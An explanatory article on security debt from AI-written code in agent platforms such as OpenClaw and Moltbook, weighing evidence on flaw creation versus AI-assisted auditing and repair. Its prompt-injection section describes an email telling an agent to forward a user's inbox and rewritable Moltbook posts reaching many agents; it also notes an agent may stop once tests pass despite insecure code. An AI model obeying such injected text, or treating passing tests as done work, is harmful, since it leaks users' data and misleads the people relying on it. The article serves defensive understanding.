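# Security debt from AI-written code in platforms that host autonomous agents

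## AI-written code, security debt and platforms that host agents

AI-written code is code that a language model produced, whether or not a person edited or read it. Language models now write a large share of new software, including the software on which other AI systems run. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to send messages, edit files or call online services, and works through many steps without a person directing each one. An agent platform is software on which agents run, hold credentials, install extensions or exchange messages. Some of these platforms have shipped with undetected security flaws.

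Much of the public evidence comes from OpenClaw and the services around it. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Users install extensions for it from ClawHub, a public registry. Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote.

### Vulnerabilities and how people find them

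A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers meant to prevent. For example, when a patient views test results on a clinic's website, the browser requests the record from the server by number. If the server doesn't check that the record belongs to that patient, any patient can read another's results by changing the number. This missing permission check is easy to overlook because nothing crashes and patients who use the site normally see the right page.

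Another example is a photo site that shrinks each picture by running an operating system command that includes the picture's file name. Nothing in the command separates the programmer's text from the visitor's, so a visitor can choose a file name that makes the server run a command of their own. The standard fix is to pass the file name separately, as data, so that the system never runs it as a command.

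Security researchers sort flaws like these into CWE classes, which are numbered types of weakness in a public catalog. A CVE is the public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability in one product. For example, OSV's *CVE-2026-32970* (2026) describes a mistake in how OpenClaw falls back from one stored credential to another, and lists the affected versions and a low severity score (2.0). Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, report over 130 CVEs disclosed against OpenClaw that year. That count is hard to interpret on its own, because it rises both when software has many flaws and when many people are looking for them.

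The two main ways to check code for security flaws automatically are static scanners and exploit tests. A static scanner reads code without running it and flags patterns that often mean trouble, such as a visitor's text flowing into a command. It is practical to run on every change, but it raises false alarms and does poorly at detecting missing permission checks, because there is no faulty line to flag. An exploit test runs the program and tries a known attack on it. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but somebody has to write the attack first, and the test finds only what its author thought of. Researchers who test AI-written code this way can report a secure-and-correct rate, the share of answers that both work and pass every security test. The rate requires working code because a program that does nothing would also pass the security tests.

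People are involved in both code review and the triage of vulnerability reports. A developer or an agent proposes a change to a code base as a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it. When outsiders report vulnerabilities, somebody has to triage the reports by deciding which are real and urgent. This work can overwhelm a project. According to OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, the project received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026, and its maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid.

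### What security debt is

Technical debt is the later work a team creates by taking a shortcut now. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021) defines the principal as the gap between the ideal decision and the one the team made, and the interest as the additional effort needed to close that gap. For example, a team that pastes the same date-handling routine into ten files has to make ten edits when the date format changes. The team knows roughly how much work that will be, and it does the work itself.

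Security debt consists of the unfixed vulnerabilities in running software. The comparison to debt is slightly imprecise, because attackers decide when the harm happens. A vulnerability can be harmless for years and then cause serious harm within hours, often to users whose data has leaked rather than to the team that wrote the code.

Definitions of security debt vary. Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025), in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components*, call it "not a well-defined concept" and note that researchers have tended to treat it as a subset of technical debt, typically indicated by vulnerabilities. ISACA's *Security Debt* extends the term to outdated systems and underresourced security programs. *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, restricts it to known vulnerabilities that have stayed open for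 more than a year. Veracode's definition makes it possible to count security debt but suits young platforms badly, because by that measure Moltbook's own code could not carry any before 2027.

It also leaves out every vulnerability that nobody has found. Those belong in the stock because an attacker can exploit a flaw that has no CVE, and defenders can't fix a flaw they don't know about. *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019) distinguishes intentional debt, where a team knowingly skips a safeguard and can control the consequences, from unintentional debt, which can build up unseen into a serious risk. Known shortcuts also tend to leave traces. *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024) examined notes in which developers admit to shortcuts and found security information that could help identify where a project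 is open to attack. Developers can't write such notes about code they haven't read.

Under the wider definition, no one can measure all security debt. Ruohonen and colleagues, for example, used records from Red Hat, which sells and maintains a large collection of open-source software. The records list each CVE, for each product, as fixed, known to affect the product but without a fix, or under investigation. For 2024 they show fixes in 466 products and 5,847 components, with 58 products and 299 components under investigation. Even well-kept records like these omit flaws that nobody has reported, so any published figure for security debt is closer to a minimum than to a total.

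The stock of security debt grows when new code ships with vulnerabilities and shrinks when people fix them or shut the software down. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025), a study based on interviews with 22 software practitioners, identifies tight deadlines, limited resources and a preference for features over security as pressures that increase the debt. AI adds to the volume of new code. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) argues that a company which accepts AI-written code without systematic review "imports security debt", much as it would by installing a library from an unknown author.

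### How coding agents write software

A coding agent is a language model with tools that reads a code base, edits files and runs programs to finish a task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agent Codex does this. An ordinary program called the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the agent's permissions and the user's request. The model then returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model returns a final message.

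An agent asked to build a password-reset page might list the files, read the existing login code, write the new page, run the tests, read an error, edit the code and run the tests again. The security of the new page depends partly on which code the agent happens to have read, because the model works from what is in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The loop also has no built-in security check. If the project's tests check only that the reset page works, the agent can stop once they pass, even if the page is insecure.

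The description of what the agent may access usually refers to a sandbox, which limits the files, network and credentials a program can reach. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies. Tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

In supervised use, a person approves risky steps, reads the changes and often sends them through a pull request. Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI and accepting the code largely unread. The model and the loop can be identical in both, so the label "AI-written" is little guide to how much human attention the code received. Many developers work somewhere in between, for example by reading the login code closely and accepting the rest with little review. Moltbook is an extreme case of vibe coding, as its founder announced that he had not written a single line of it.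 *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) warns that without explicit safeguards, insecure patterns in vibe-coded software can build up into long-term security debt.

### The parts of an agent platform

OpenClaw is a convenient example because its code and documentation are public. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes its central component, the gateway, as a single long-running program that holds all the messaging connections and links the user's devices. By default, only programs on the same machine can reach the gateway, but *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, reports that misconfigurations often expose it to the public internet.

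When a message arrives, the gateway starts a loop much like the one in Codex. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, it assembles the context, queries the model, runs the tools the model requests, sends the reply and saves the record. The model is replaceable and often runs on another company's servers. The saved record goes into a database, and the platform also keeps a longer memory. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that this memory carries past interactions and user preferences into later sessions.

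To be useful, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for email, calendars, cloud services and the model provider. OpenClaw's documentation on secrets recommends storing references instead, which keeps the credentials out of prompts and settings files. It also warns that the agent can still read any readable copy left in a file it can open.

Extensions are either skills, which give an agent instructions, code or both, or plugins, which are code that loads into the gateway program itself. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), the platform places a skill's text directly in the model's context, and anything the skill runs has the same privileges as the agent's operator. The design assumes that the operator chose every skill and agrees with its contents. This is a strong assumption for a registry that, by *ASTELD*'s count, had passed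 40,000 entries by April 2026. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page, anyone with an old enough account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, can upload, subject to automated checks and moderation.

Finally, agents receive messages from other agents, either inside one gateway or through an outside service like Moltbook. For each of these connections, developers must decide where to put a trust boundary, a line at which software must check identity and permission. OpenClaw draws one boundary around the whole gateway, so everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's powers.

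Niu and colleagues compare these parts with those of an ordinary computer and list the protections that ordinary computers gained over decades but agent platforms still lack.

| Part of the agent platform | Counterpart on an ordinary computer | Missing protection |
|---|---|---|
| Public marketplace for skills | Software package repository | Signatures, review, sandboxing |
| Model's context window | A program's private memory | Separation of text from different sources |
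| Long-term memory files | File storage | Access control, checks for tampering |
| Plugins | Extensions that load into a running program | Signatures, separate privileges |
| Email and chat connections | Channels between programs | Proof of identity for each channel |

The comparison has limits, as they acknowledge, because ordinary computers do not always have these protections switched on and some agent platforms have parts of them. Still, it suggests that most of the gaps, though not the context window, are old problems with known remedies.

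### Prompt injection and the reach of a flaw

A language model receives everything as text, including the operator's rules, the user's request, the skill and the web page it has just opened. Prompt injection is text that an agent receives as data but obeys as an instruction. For example, if a user asks an agent to summarize an email, and the email says to forward the whole inbox to some address, the agent may forward the inbox. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent and only has to put text where the agent will read it.

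This closely resembles the photo site's flaw, in which the operating system treated a file name as a command. The site's programmer could separate data from instructions completely, but nobody has an equally dependable way to do that with a language model. Codex labels each piece of its prompt with a role that carries more or less weight. These labels help, but the model still has to interpret the whole text.

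The consequences of an injected instruction depend on what the agent can do. A chatbot without tools that follows one writes something silly or offensive, but an agent with tools can send emails, delete files or pass on credentials. An agent like OpenClaw runs all the time, so it may do this while its owner is asleep.

An ordinary web flaw becomes more serious for the same reason. A stranger who can edit other people's posts on a hobby forum can vandalize it, but if the readers are agents with tools and credentials, the stranger can also send instructions to all of them. This was possible on Moltbook, where a missing access rule in the database let anyone rewrite posts that, as Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* points out, thousands of agents were reading. The missing rule is the same kind of flaw as the clinic's missing permission check, and a scanner or a database expert would have rated its severity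 without taking agents into account.

### Three views of how serious the problem is

Some think security flaws are accumulating because models and hurried developers add them faster than anyone fixes them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) warns that each flaw can also become a template for new ones. Optimists expect AI to find and fix flaws faster than it writes them, and they can point to projects such as OpenClaw that already run AI security tools on their own code. Others think some flaws will always get through and would focus on limiting what any one of them can reach, in line with the advice in OpenClaw's *Security trust model* to "assume the model can be manipulated".

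These views are compatible up to a point, and a sensible platform would act on all of them. They disagree about what to prioritize, and the answer depends largely on facts, such as how often AI-written code is vulnerable and whether it is any worse than human-written code. If it is no worse, and reviewers catch most of the flaws, concern about mounting security debt has to rest on the volume of code alone. If agents copy flaws from existing code, old flaws lead to new ones, and cleaning up old code is worth more than it looks. The optimistic view requires checks that keep pace with the code, including triage and repair of the flaws they find. The case for limiting reach is strongest if one flaw on a shared platform can harm many agents at once, but sandboxes and permission checks are also software, and AI may well have written them.

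## The case that flaws are piling up faster than they are fixed

Flaws can pile up faster than they are fixed, even if AI writes code no worse than people do, if AI increases the amount of code while the number of flaws people can fix stays about the same. Chris Wysopal, Veracode's chief security evangelist, said in ITPro's *Enterprises still can't get a handle on software security debt* that "the pace of flaw creation is outstripping the current capacity for remediation".

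Hanqing Zhao runs a Georgia Tech project that traces published CVEs to AI coding tools. "More AI code means more AI-introduced vulnerabilities", he said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. He says even teams that review their code "aren't going to catch everything when half the codebase is machine-generated". In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* he adds that millions of developers use the same models, which tend to repeat the same mistakes, so an attacker who finds one mistake can search for it in thousands of other projects. (Defenders can run the same search.) Zhao also worries about people who run agents on their own machines, where an attacker may need only one flaw in a connector that somebody installed and never reviewed.

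Four researchers at ETH Zurich warn in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that code bases "can increasingly degrade in security" if agents write more, people review less and nobody keeps fixing the old flaws. Because agents tend to copy old flaws, those left unfixed could raise the number of flaws in later changes.

### The arithmetic

The argument fits on one line:

*new debt per month = changes accepted × flaws per change × share of flaws that checks miss − flaws fixed*

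In an invented example, an agent platform accepts 1,000 changes a month, with an average of one flaw in every 20 changes, or 50 flaws a month. Tests and reviewers miss 40% of them, so 20 reach users. The maintainers also fix 20 older flaws a month, so the debt stays level.

Now suppose coding agents triple the volume to 3,000 changes a month and everything else stays the same. The platform ships 60 flaws a month and the maintainers still fix 20. The debt then grows by 40 flaws a month, or 480 a year, even though the average change is as secure as before.

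To stop the backlog from growing, the maintainers could fix 60 flaws a month instead of 20, cut the flaw rate to one in 60 changes, or catch 87% of new flaws instead of 60%. Because the first three terms are multiplied together, a combination of smaller improvements would also be enough, such as halving the flaw rate and catching 73% of new flaws.

But people who hold this view expect the terms to get worse together. Reviewers who face three times as many changes have less time for each. Veracode's *AI, Application Security, and the Illusion of Control* argues that developers under deadline pressure accept working code they don't fully understand, and that they lose practice at spotting problems when they only approve what the machine drafts. If the missed share in the example rose from 40% to 50%, the debt would grow by 55 a month instead of 40. Triage also takes time away from repairs,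 especially when more than half of the reports are invalid, as at OpenClaw.

### How much code AI writes

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that Google's engineers still have to approve that code. Nobody has measured the share of new code that AI generates across the whole industry.

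Other estimates are lower. EconoTimes cites a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, in which 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the share at roughly half in organizations that have adopted AI coding tools. The ETH researchers cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work.

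These figures show that AI writes a lot of code, but the arithmetic depends on the total amount of code, which a share doesn't measure. If Google's engineers shipped as much code as before and AI wrote three quarters of it, the first term wouldn't change. *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Pichai no longer considered the percentage relevant, and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

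Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) comes closer to measuring volume. Apiiro, which sells application security software, analyzed code from several thousand developers and tens of thousands of repositories in what it calls Fortune 50 enterprises. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed but heighten security* (2025) attributes the data to a single Fortune 20 company with more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 repositories, so the results may reflect one company's habits.

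Developers with AI assistants made three to four times as many commits (saved sets of edits) as their colleagues without them, but they bundled these into much larger pull requests, the number of which fell by nearly a third. Whether "changes accepted" went up or down therefore depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted. Commits are probably the better guide to how much code there is, and pull requests to how many separate reviews it gets. Keen adopters may also have been more productive to begin with.

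Apiiro reported that by June 2025, AI-written code was adding more than 10,000 new security findings a month, ten times as many as in December 2024. A finding could be a risky open-source dependency, an insecure coding pattern, an exposed password or key, or a misconfigured cloud service. Apiiro counted what its analysis flagged and didn't report how many of these findings an attacker could exploit.

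The fourfold figure in the title compares developers with and without assistants, while the tenfold figure compares two months, and more developers may have started using assistants in between. Dividing ten by four therefore doesn't show that AI-written code is two and a half times as risky.

Apiiro also reports that syntax errors in AI-written code fell by 76% and logic bugs by more than 60%, but design flaws rose by 153% and flaws that let users gain permissions they shouldn't have rose by 322%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, it is especially worrying for agent platforms because they rely heavily on permissions.

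### Backlogs and repair times

Veracode's annual report draws on the newest large dataset on flaw repair, which covers 1.6 million applications and 141.3 million raw findings. The results are mixed on whether flaws are piling up faster than they are fixed.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with flaws open for more than a year | 74% | 82% |
| Organizations with severe, easily exploited flaws open that long | 50% | 60% |
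| Applications with flaws open for more than a year | 42% | 49% |
| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Applications with a high-severity flaw | 56% | 51% |
| Share of findings both severe and likely to be exploited | 8.3% | 11.3% |
| Time until half of flaws are fixed | 252 days | 243 days |

Old flaws became more widespread, even though slightly fewer applications had flaws and teams fixed them slightly faster. Veracode says repair improved too little to keep up, and that the backlog "inevitably grows" as long as teams find flaws faster than they fix them. The median organization fixes around 10% of its flaws each month, a rate that has barely changed.

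That conclusion depends on the invented example's assumption that maintainers fix 20 flaws a month however many are waiting. If they instead fixed 10% of the open flaws each month, tripling the inflow would raise the debt from 200 to 600 and no further, because they would then be fixing 60 a month, as many as arrive. That would still be a serious problem. Teams can only sustain a fixed percentage if they find more hours or better tools as the backlog grows.

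The repair times suggest that teams fix the easy flaws and leave the rest. About 28% of flaws are still open after two years, and 10% after five. If teams kept up the pace of the first 243 days, only about one in eight would still be open after two years. According to Veracode's *Why AI Changes Everything About Software Risk*, teams take more than 13 months to fix half of their improper input validation flaws, a well-known type that includes letting a visitor's text run as a database command.

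Flaws in third-party code take even longer to fix. Half are still open after 358 days, partly because updating one library can break another that relies on it. Third-party code accounts for only 9% of all year-old flaws but 66% of the severe, easily exploited ones.

AI coding tools can add to the backlog of flaws even when the code they write has none. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security. In the survey, 60% said that AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components in their code, while 16% said the opposite. 58% said they were shipping code too fast for security review to keep up.

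In the same survey, the most common reason for delaying fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by lack of time (22%). Abby Kearns, who wrote the article, concludes that more scanning won't help much where teams already know about a flaw but are afraid to install the fix. Putting someone in charge of AI threats may help. Among teams with a dedicated role or team for them, 43% fix most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others, though better-funded teams may be more likely both to have such a role and to fix alerts quickly.

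None of this shows that AI caused the backlog. Veracode acknowledges that its data doesn't measure AI's effect, and it lists better testing as one reason the numbers rose. Its figures also lag, because a flaw counted as debt in the 2026 edition must have been open since 2025 or earlier, when AI wrote at most about half of the new code even at Google. This lag makes the rise from 74% to 82% weak evidence about today's agents. If agents are adding to the debt, most of the effect hasn't shown up in these figures yet.

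### Objections and replies

Not every scanner finding is an exploitable vulnerability. More than four fifths of Veracode's findings came from static scanners, and raw counts can also be badly wrong for reasons other than false alarms. Some developers mistakenly scanned the wrong folders, and when they scanned the right ones, the system recorded thousands of findings as "fixed". Veracode removed these events from its analysis after noticing that 0.01% of cases accounted for more than a tenth of all closed findings.

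Even most of the real flaws may not matter much. Veracode rates only 11.3% of findings as both severe and likely to be exploited. In the invented example, that would be about seven of the 60 flaws shipped each month. Maintainers who can fix 20 a month could fix all seven first, though total debt would still grow by 40 flaws a month.

Wysopal largely accepts this. "It is not about fixing everything", he told ITPro, and he advises teams to focus on the dangerous 11.3%. But the share of organizations with old, dangerous flaws rose from 50% to 60%, so many teams either aren't prioritizing this way or can't install the fixes they need.

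Wysopal also argues against leaving the other flaws alone, because AI is making old flaws easier to find. "We are compressing time", he says in Veracode's *AI Coding Tools Are Creating a Security Gap We Must Close Immediately*, meaning that flaws which built up over years are now being found within months. A flaw that was safe to ignore because nobody would bother looking for it may not stay safe. This is a good argument for treating exploitability ratings as temporary, though some flagged code is harmless no matter who looks at it.

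The flaw rate could also fall. Veracode's average test results have barely moved in a year, but the best model it tested did clearly better than most. On those tests, switching from a typical model to the best one would remove about a third of the flaws. In the example, that would cut the monthly growth in debt from 40 to 20, but offsetting a tripling of volume would take a two-thirds cut in the flaw rate. Later models may achieve that, and the ETH researchers note that newer generations produce fewer vulnerabilities.

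They reply that the rate depends on the code base as well as the model. An agent that writes secure code in an empty folder may write insecure code next to insecure examples. The same researchers found that agents also write more secure code when the surrounding code is secure. Early cleanup could therefore lower a young platform's flaw rate, and delay could raise it, even if the model stays the same.

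Several of the sources making this case have a commercial interest in it. Veracode sells scanning and automated repair, and its report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. Apiiro's article recommends buying the company's own security agent. Kearns is chief executive of ActiveState, which helped sponsor the survey she describes. These interests don't make the numbers wrong, and Veracode published several that weaken its own case, including the fall in applications with flaws. But a company that sells scanners benefits when a broad definition of a finding produces an alarming total.

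Zhao and the ETH researchers, who are academics, share this concern, but their evidence is about where flaws come from and how agents copy them. The claim that repair is falling behind rests mainly on Veracode's data and a survey partly funded by another software company. An independent test would follow a set of projects for a year or two, count the exploitable flaws added to and removed from each one, and measure how much of the code AI wrote.

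## The case that AI will find and fix flaws faster than it writes them

Optimists think AI will let maintainers find and fix many more flaws than they do now, contrary to the assumption behind projections of growing security debt. A model that can write code can also read it, and a company can run many copies over a whole code base, then repeat the audit after each release or whenever a better model comes out. If the cost of auditing code falls as fast as the cost of writing it, the amount of checking can grow with the amount of code.

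Defenders may have two further advantages. Old code contains a finite number of flaws, so each repair leaves attackers fewer to find. Defenders can also audit new code before it reaches most users. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Three of the five had been in the code for only days when developers fixed them. If fixing flaws this quickly became normal, most wouldn't last long enough to do harm, no matter how many AI introduced.

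Proponents of this case include OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits, and Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw. Steinberger announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, according to SecurityWeek. None of them thinks finding flaws is enough. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* calls it "the easy part", and OpenAI writes that "discovery alone does not protect users".

### How an AI-assisted audit works

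Anthropic and OpenAI both sell tools that find and fix flaws in code. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Anthropic's Claude Code Security, released as a preview in February 2026. Unlike a static scanner, this tool analyzes how the parts of a program interact and where data flows between them. It then rechecks its findings to remove false alarms, rates each one for severity and confidence, and proposes a fix that a person has to approve. Developers reportedly used it to find more than 500 flaws in open-source code that experts had missed for decades.

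OpenAI's equivalent, Codex Security, can scan a whole code base, part of one, or a single change. OpenAI says the tool can also check findings a team already has, from scanners or outside reports, and draft patches for them in bulk. That would help the many companies in Veracode's data with flaws that have been open for more than a year.

A full audit also needs people. The best-documented example is Patch the Planet, a program that OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched in June 2026 to audit open-source software. Each audit begins with scoping, in which security engineers ask the maintainers what the software has to protect and which parts earlier reviews neglected.

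The models then search for flaws in several ways. One is to take an old CVE, identify the underlying mistake and look for it elsewhere. Another is fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of strange or damaged inputs and watching for failures. A third is to give identical inputs to two programs that implement the same standard and investigate any difference in behavior. Much of the labor in these methods is writing the test software, and this is where the models save the most time. Trail of Bits says GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, took less than a day to build a fuzzing setup that would have taken one of the firm's experts two or three weeks.

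Next, the model or an engineer reproduces the suspected flaw to show that it causes a real failure. Other AI agents discard duplicates and likely false alarms. Trail of Bits engineers then review every remaining finding by hand, compare it with the project's own documentation and correct its severity rating before a maintainer sees it. The engineers usually supply a patch, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it and when to disclose the flaw. Maintainers normally wait until the flaw is fixed, because a public description also helps attackers.

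### Results of Patch the Planet

In the first week, Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 issues across 19 projects. By the time it published those figures, maintainers had merged 37 of the pull requests and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. The figures include some pull requests that added tests or features instead of fixing flaws, but they leave out most of what the engineers reported privately.

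A later, undated tally from Trail of Bits covers 2,055 reported issues in 72 code bases. Trail of Bits engineers had written patches for 679 of the issues. Maintainers had accepted 472 of those patches, and 207 were still open. The other 1,376 issues, two thirds of the total, were confirmed but had no patch.

So even a program that exists to supply patches finds flaws about three times as fast as it writes fixes. The flaws existed before the audits, and each accepted patch removed one, so this gap doesn't mean that the audits increased security debt. The remaining flaws are now known, which lets maintainers plan repairs, but a list of them would also be useful to attackers.

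The tally doesn't show how many flaws the audits missed. Trail of Bits publishes comments from maintainers. In one, a maintainer says the engineers found nine new vulnerabilities in four days in a project that had had a security audit the year before. In another, a maintainer says some of the bugs had escaped several audits "and an extensive LLM bug finding campaign". Trail of Bits presumably chose these comments to advertise its work, but if an earlier extensive AI search missed real flaws, its own search probably did too.

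*Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (Ticong, 2026) describes a similar exercise by Anthropic, whose model Claude flagged 493 issues in 25 projects, including protections that had silently stopped working. Some of the findings prompted fixes in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Anthropic aimed partly to reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake, who calls such a reduction "the one thing that reliably works".

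Much of this evidence comes from old code that people wrote. For example, OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Such results are good evidence that AI can reduce the stock of old flaws, but a young platform that changes every day is a better test of whether it can keep up with new ones.

### OpenClaw's record

SecurityWeek reports that in January 2026 the security group Cisco Talos called OpenClaw "groundbreaking" but also "an absolute nightmare" for security. In February the security company AISLE said that within a couple of weeks its autonomous AI system had found, disclosed and fixed 15 of the 73 OpenClaw vulnerabilities made public by then.

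OpenClaw gives separate figures for the reports rated critical among the 1,309 it had received by April 30:

| | All reports | Rated critical |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,309 | 109 |
| Published as vulnerabilities | 535 | 14 |
| Closed as invalid | 746 | 95 |
| Reports read per published vulnerability | 2.4 | 7.8 |

Maintainers had to read about eight alarming reports to find each real critical flaw. Many of the invalid reports described intended behavior, such as an agent's ability to run commands. Still, 535 published vulnerabilities in under four months is a lot for one project. They included authentication errors, ways around the sandbox and mistakes in how the software asks for a person's approval.

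Steinberger says that far fewer reports were arriving by the end of April because the project had become safer. Its developers had moved features out of the core program into plugins, started testing complete agent tasks on every pull request and given up some features for security. These changes may well explain some of the drop. But the project had also published a document defining what counts as a vulnerability, which would discourage invalid reports without making the software safer.

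Trail of Bits' audit of OpenClaw under Patch the Planet is also good evidence. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's own account, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities: two of high severity, 16 medium, six low and none critical. OpenClaw's developers had fixed all the actionable ones by the time they announced the results in September.

Many of the flaws were permission errors of four kinds:

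- An agent's request passed through several steps, and the limits on the original request didn't carry over to the later ones.
- The software had more than one internal name for the same thing, so a rule written for one name could fail to cover another.
- The software checked permission for one resource or action and then used a different one.
- Someone withdrew a permission, but an agent already at work went on using it.

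The last kind of flaw hardly matters on a website that answers each request in a fraction of a second, but it matters for an agent that may work on one task for hours. The fix is to check permission again at each step. Static scanners tend to miss permission errors, so the fact that an AI-assisted audit found these supports the optimists' case.

The absence of critical flaws is also encouraging after 14 in the first four months, though the two sets of severity ratings may not be comparable. The auditors weren't entirely independent, since OpenAI sponsored the audit, supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. The main gap is that nobody has published how many new flaws entered OpenClaw's code over the same months. Without that number, no one can say whether its developers are removing flaws faster than they add them.

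### The triage bottleneck

AI makes it easy to produce a bug report but not to assess one. If each of OpenClaw's 1,309 reports took an hour to assess, the work would occupy two people full time for 16 weeks. Steinberger writes that handling a report used to mean dropping everything to reproduce it, inspect the code and ship a patch, and that doing this "fifteen times a day breaks the process".

The best-known reward program to end because of AI-generated reports is that of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. Curl began paying people who reported real vulnerabilities in 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026) describes the decision as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had complained of "death by a thousand slops", meaning AI-generated reports that sound technical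 but describe nothing an attacker could use.

However, curl remained open to outside reports and to AI. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. The project moved its reporting to GitHub when it ended the payments. daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) explains that it soon returned to the specialist service HackerOne because the move had been a mistake. In June, curl was among the first projects to join Patch the Planet. Its experience suggests the problem is less AI than paying strangers for reports that take almost no effort to write.

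Trail of Bits argues that AI can also do much of the work of sorting reported flaws. Simple tools spot duplicates well. False positives and exaggerated severity are harder to deal with, because models tend to rate everything critical unless told otherwise. The best remedy it found was a clear document for each project that states what the software protects and from whom. For one Python cryptography project, such documentation was "dramatically effective" at cutting false positives.

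But an expert still has to make the last check. OpenAI warns that even its best models produce many false positives, and each project in Patch the Planet gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a full week. Few projects can arrange that on their own. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors who handle security for PHP, the programming language behind some 70% of websites. One of them reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the group gives a verdict.

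Automatic checks also create work for authors whose extensions they wrongly flag as suspicious. In one month, ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues, and OpenClaw says about 460 of them were appeals from such authors.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web programs, the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. An optimist would say that AI can make this speed normal by drafting the patch and testing that it breaks nothing else. Trail of Bits has published tools for both jobs.

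Repairing a known flaw can be slow. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, traces one serious PHP flaw to an outside audit in 2024. The security team knew about the flaw but couldn't agree on a fix, because the options risked breaking existing websites or required changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. Nobody knew how to turn the flaw into a serious attack, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP had other work. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

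A model could have written a patch for any of those options, but it couldn't have decided which websites to break or made the developers of all those add-ons change their code. The survey respondents who delayed fixes for fear of breaking something had the same problem. This is probably the strongest objection to the optimists, since better models will help least with such decisions. The objection is weaker for young platforms such as OpenClaw, which have fewer old programs to protect and have shown that they will drop features to close a hole.

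### The race between patches and attacks

Attackers can use the same models. CSIS expects tools like Claude Code Security to speed up both attackers and defenders and leave the balance between them "fundamentally unaffected". It adds that these tools examine source code, but many break-ins result from how people configure and run the software, and that AI reviewers are vulnerable to prompt injection.

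One reply is that defenders benefit more than attackers when both find the same flaws. OpenAI says that one of its models found a flaw in Firefox, and that Mozilla, the browser's developer, fixed it two days before a hacking contest. Five of the six teams due to attack Firefox then withdrew, which suggests that several had been relying on that flaw. Defenders also had better tools for a time, because OpenAI restricts access to its strongest security models. Both advantages shrink once attackers have comparable models, or if people are slow to install the fixes.

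A case involving PHP tested this in October 2026. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that early in August, researchers at the security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a way to take over machines that run PHP. The attack relied on two flaws, including the one from 2024, which had looked too hard to exploit at the time. The discovery came through Patch the Planet, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026).

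A small group then kept the secret for about ten weeks while developers prepared a fix that changed some 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code. They also sent the fix privately to the largest web hosts. The secrecy mattered because attackers can learn from a published patch what it repairs, and AI shortens the time they need to build an attack from it.

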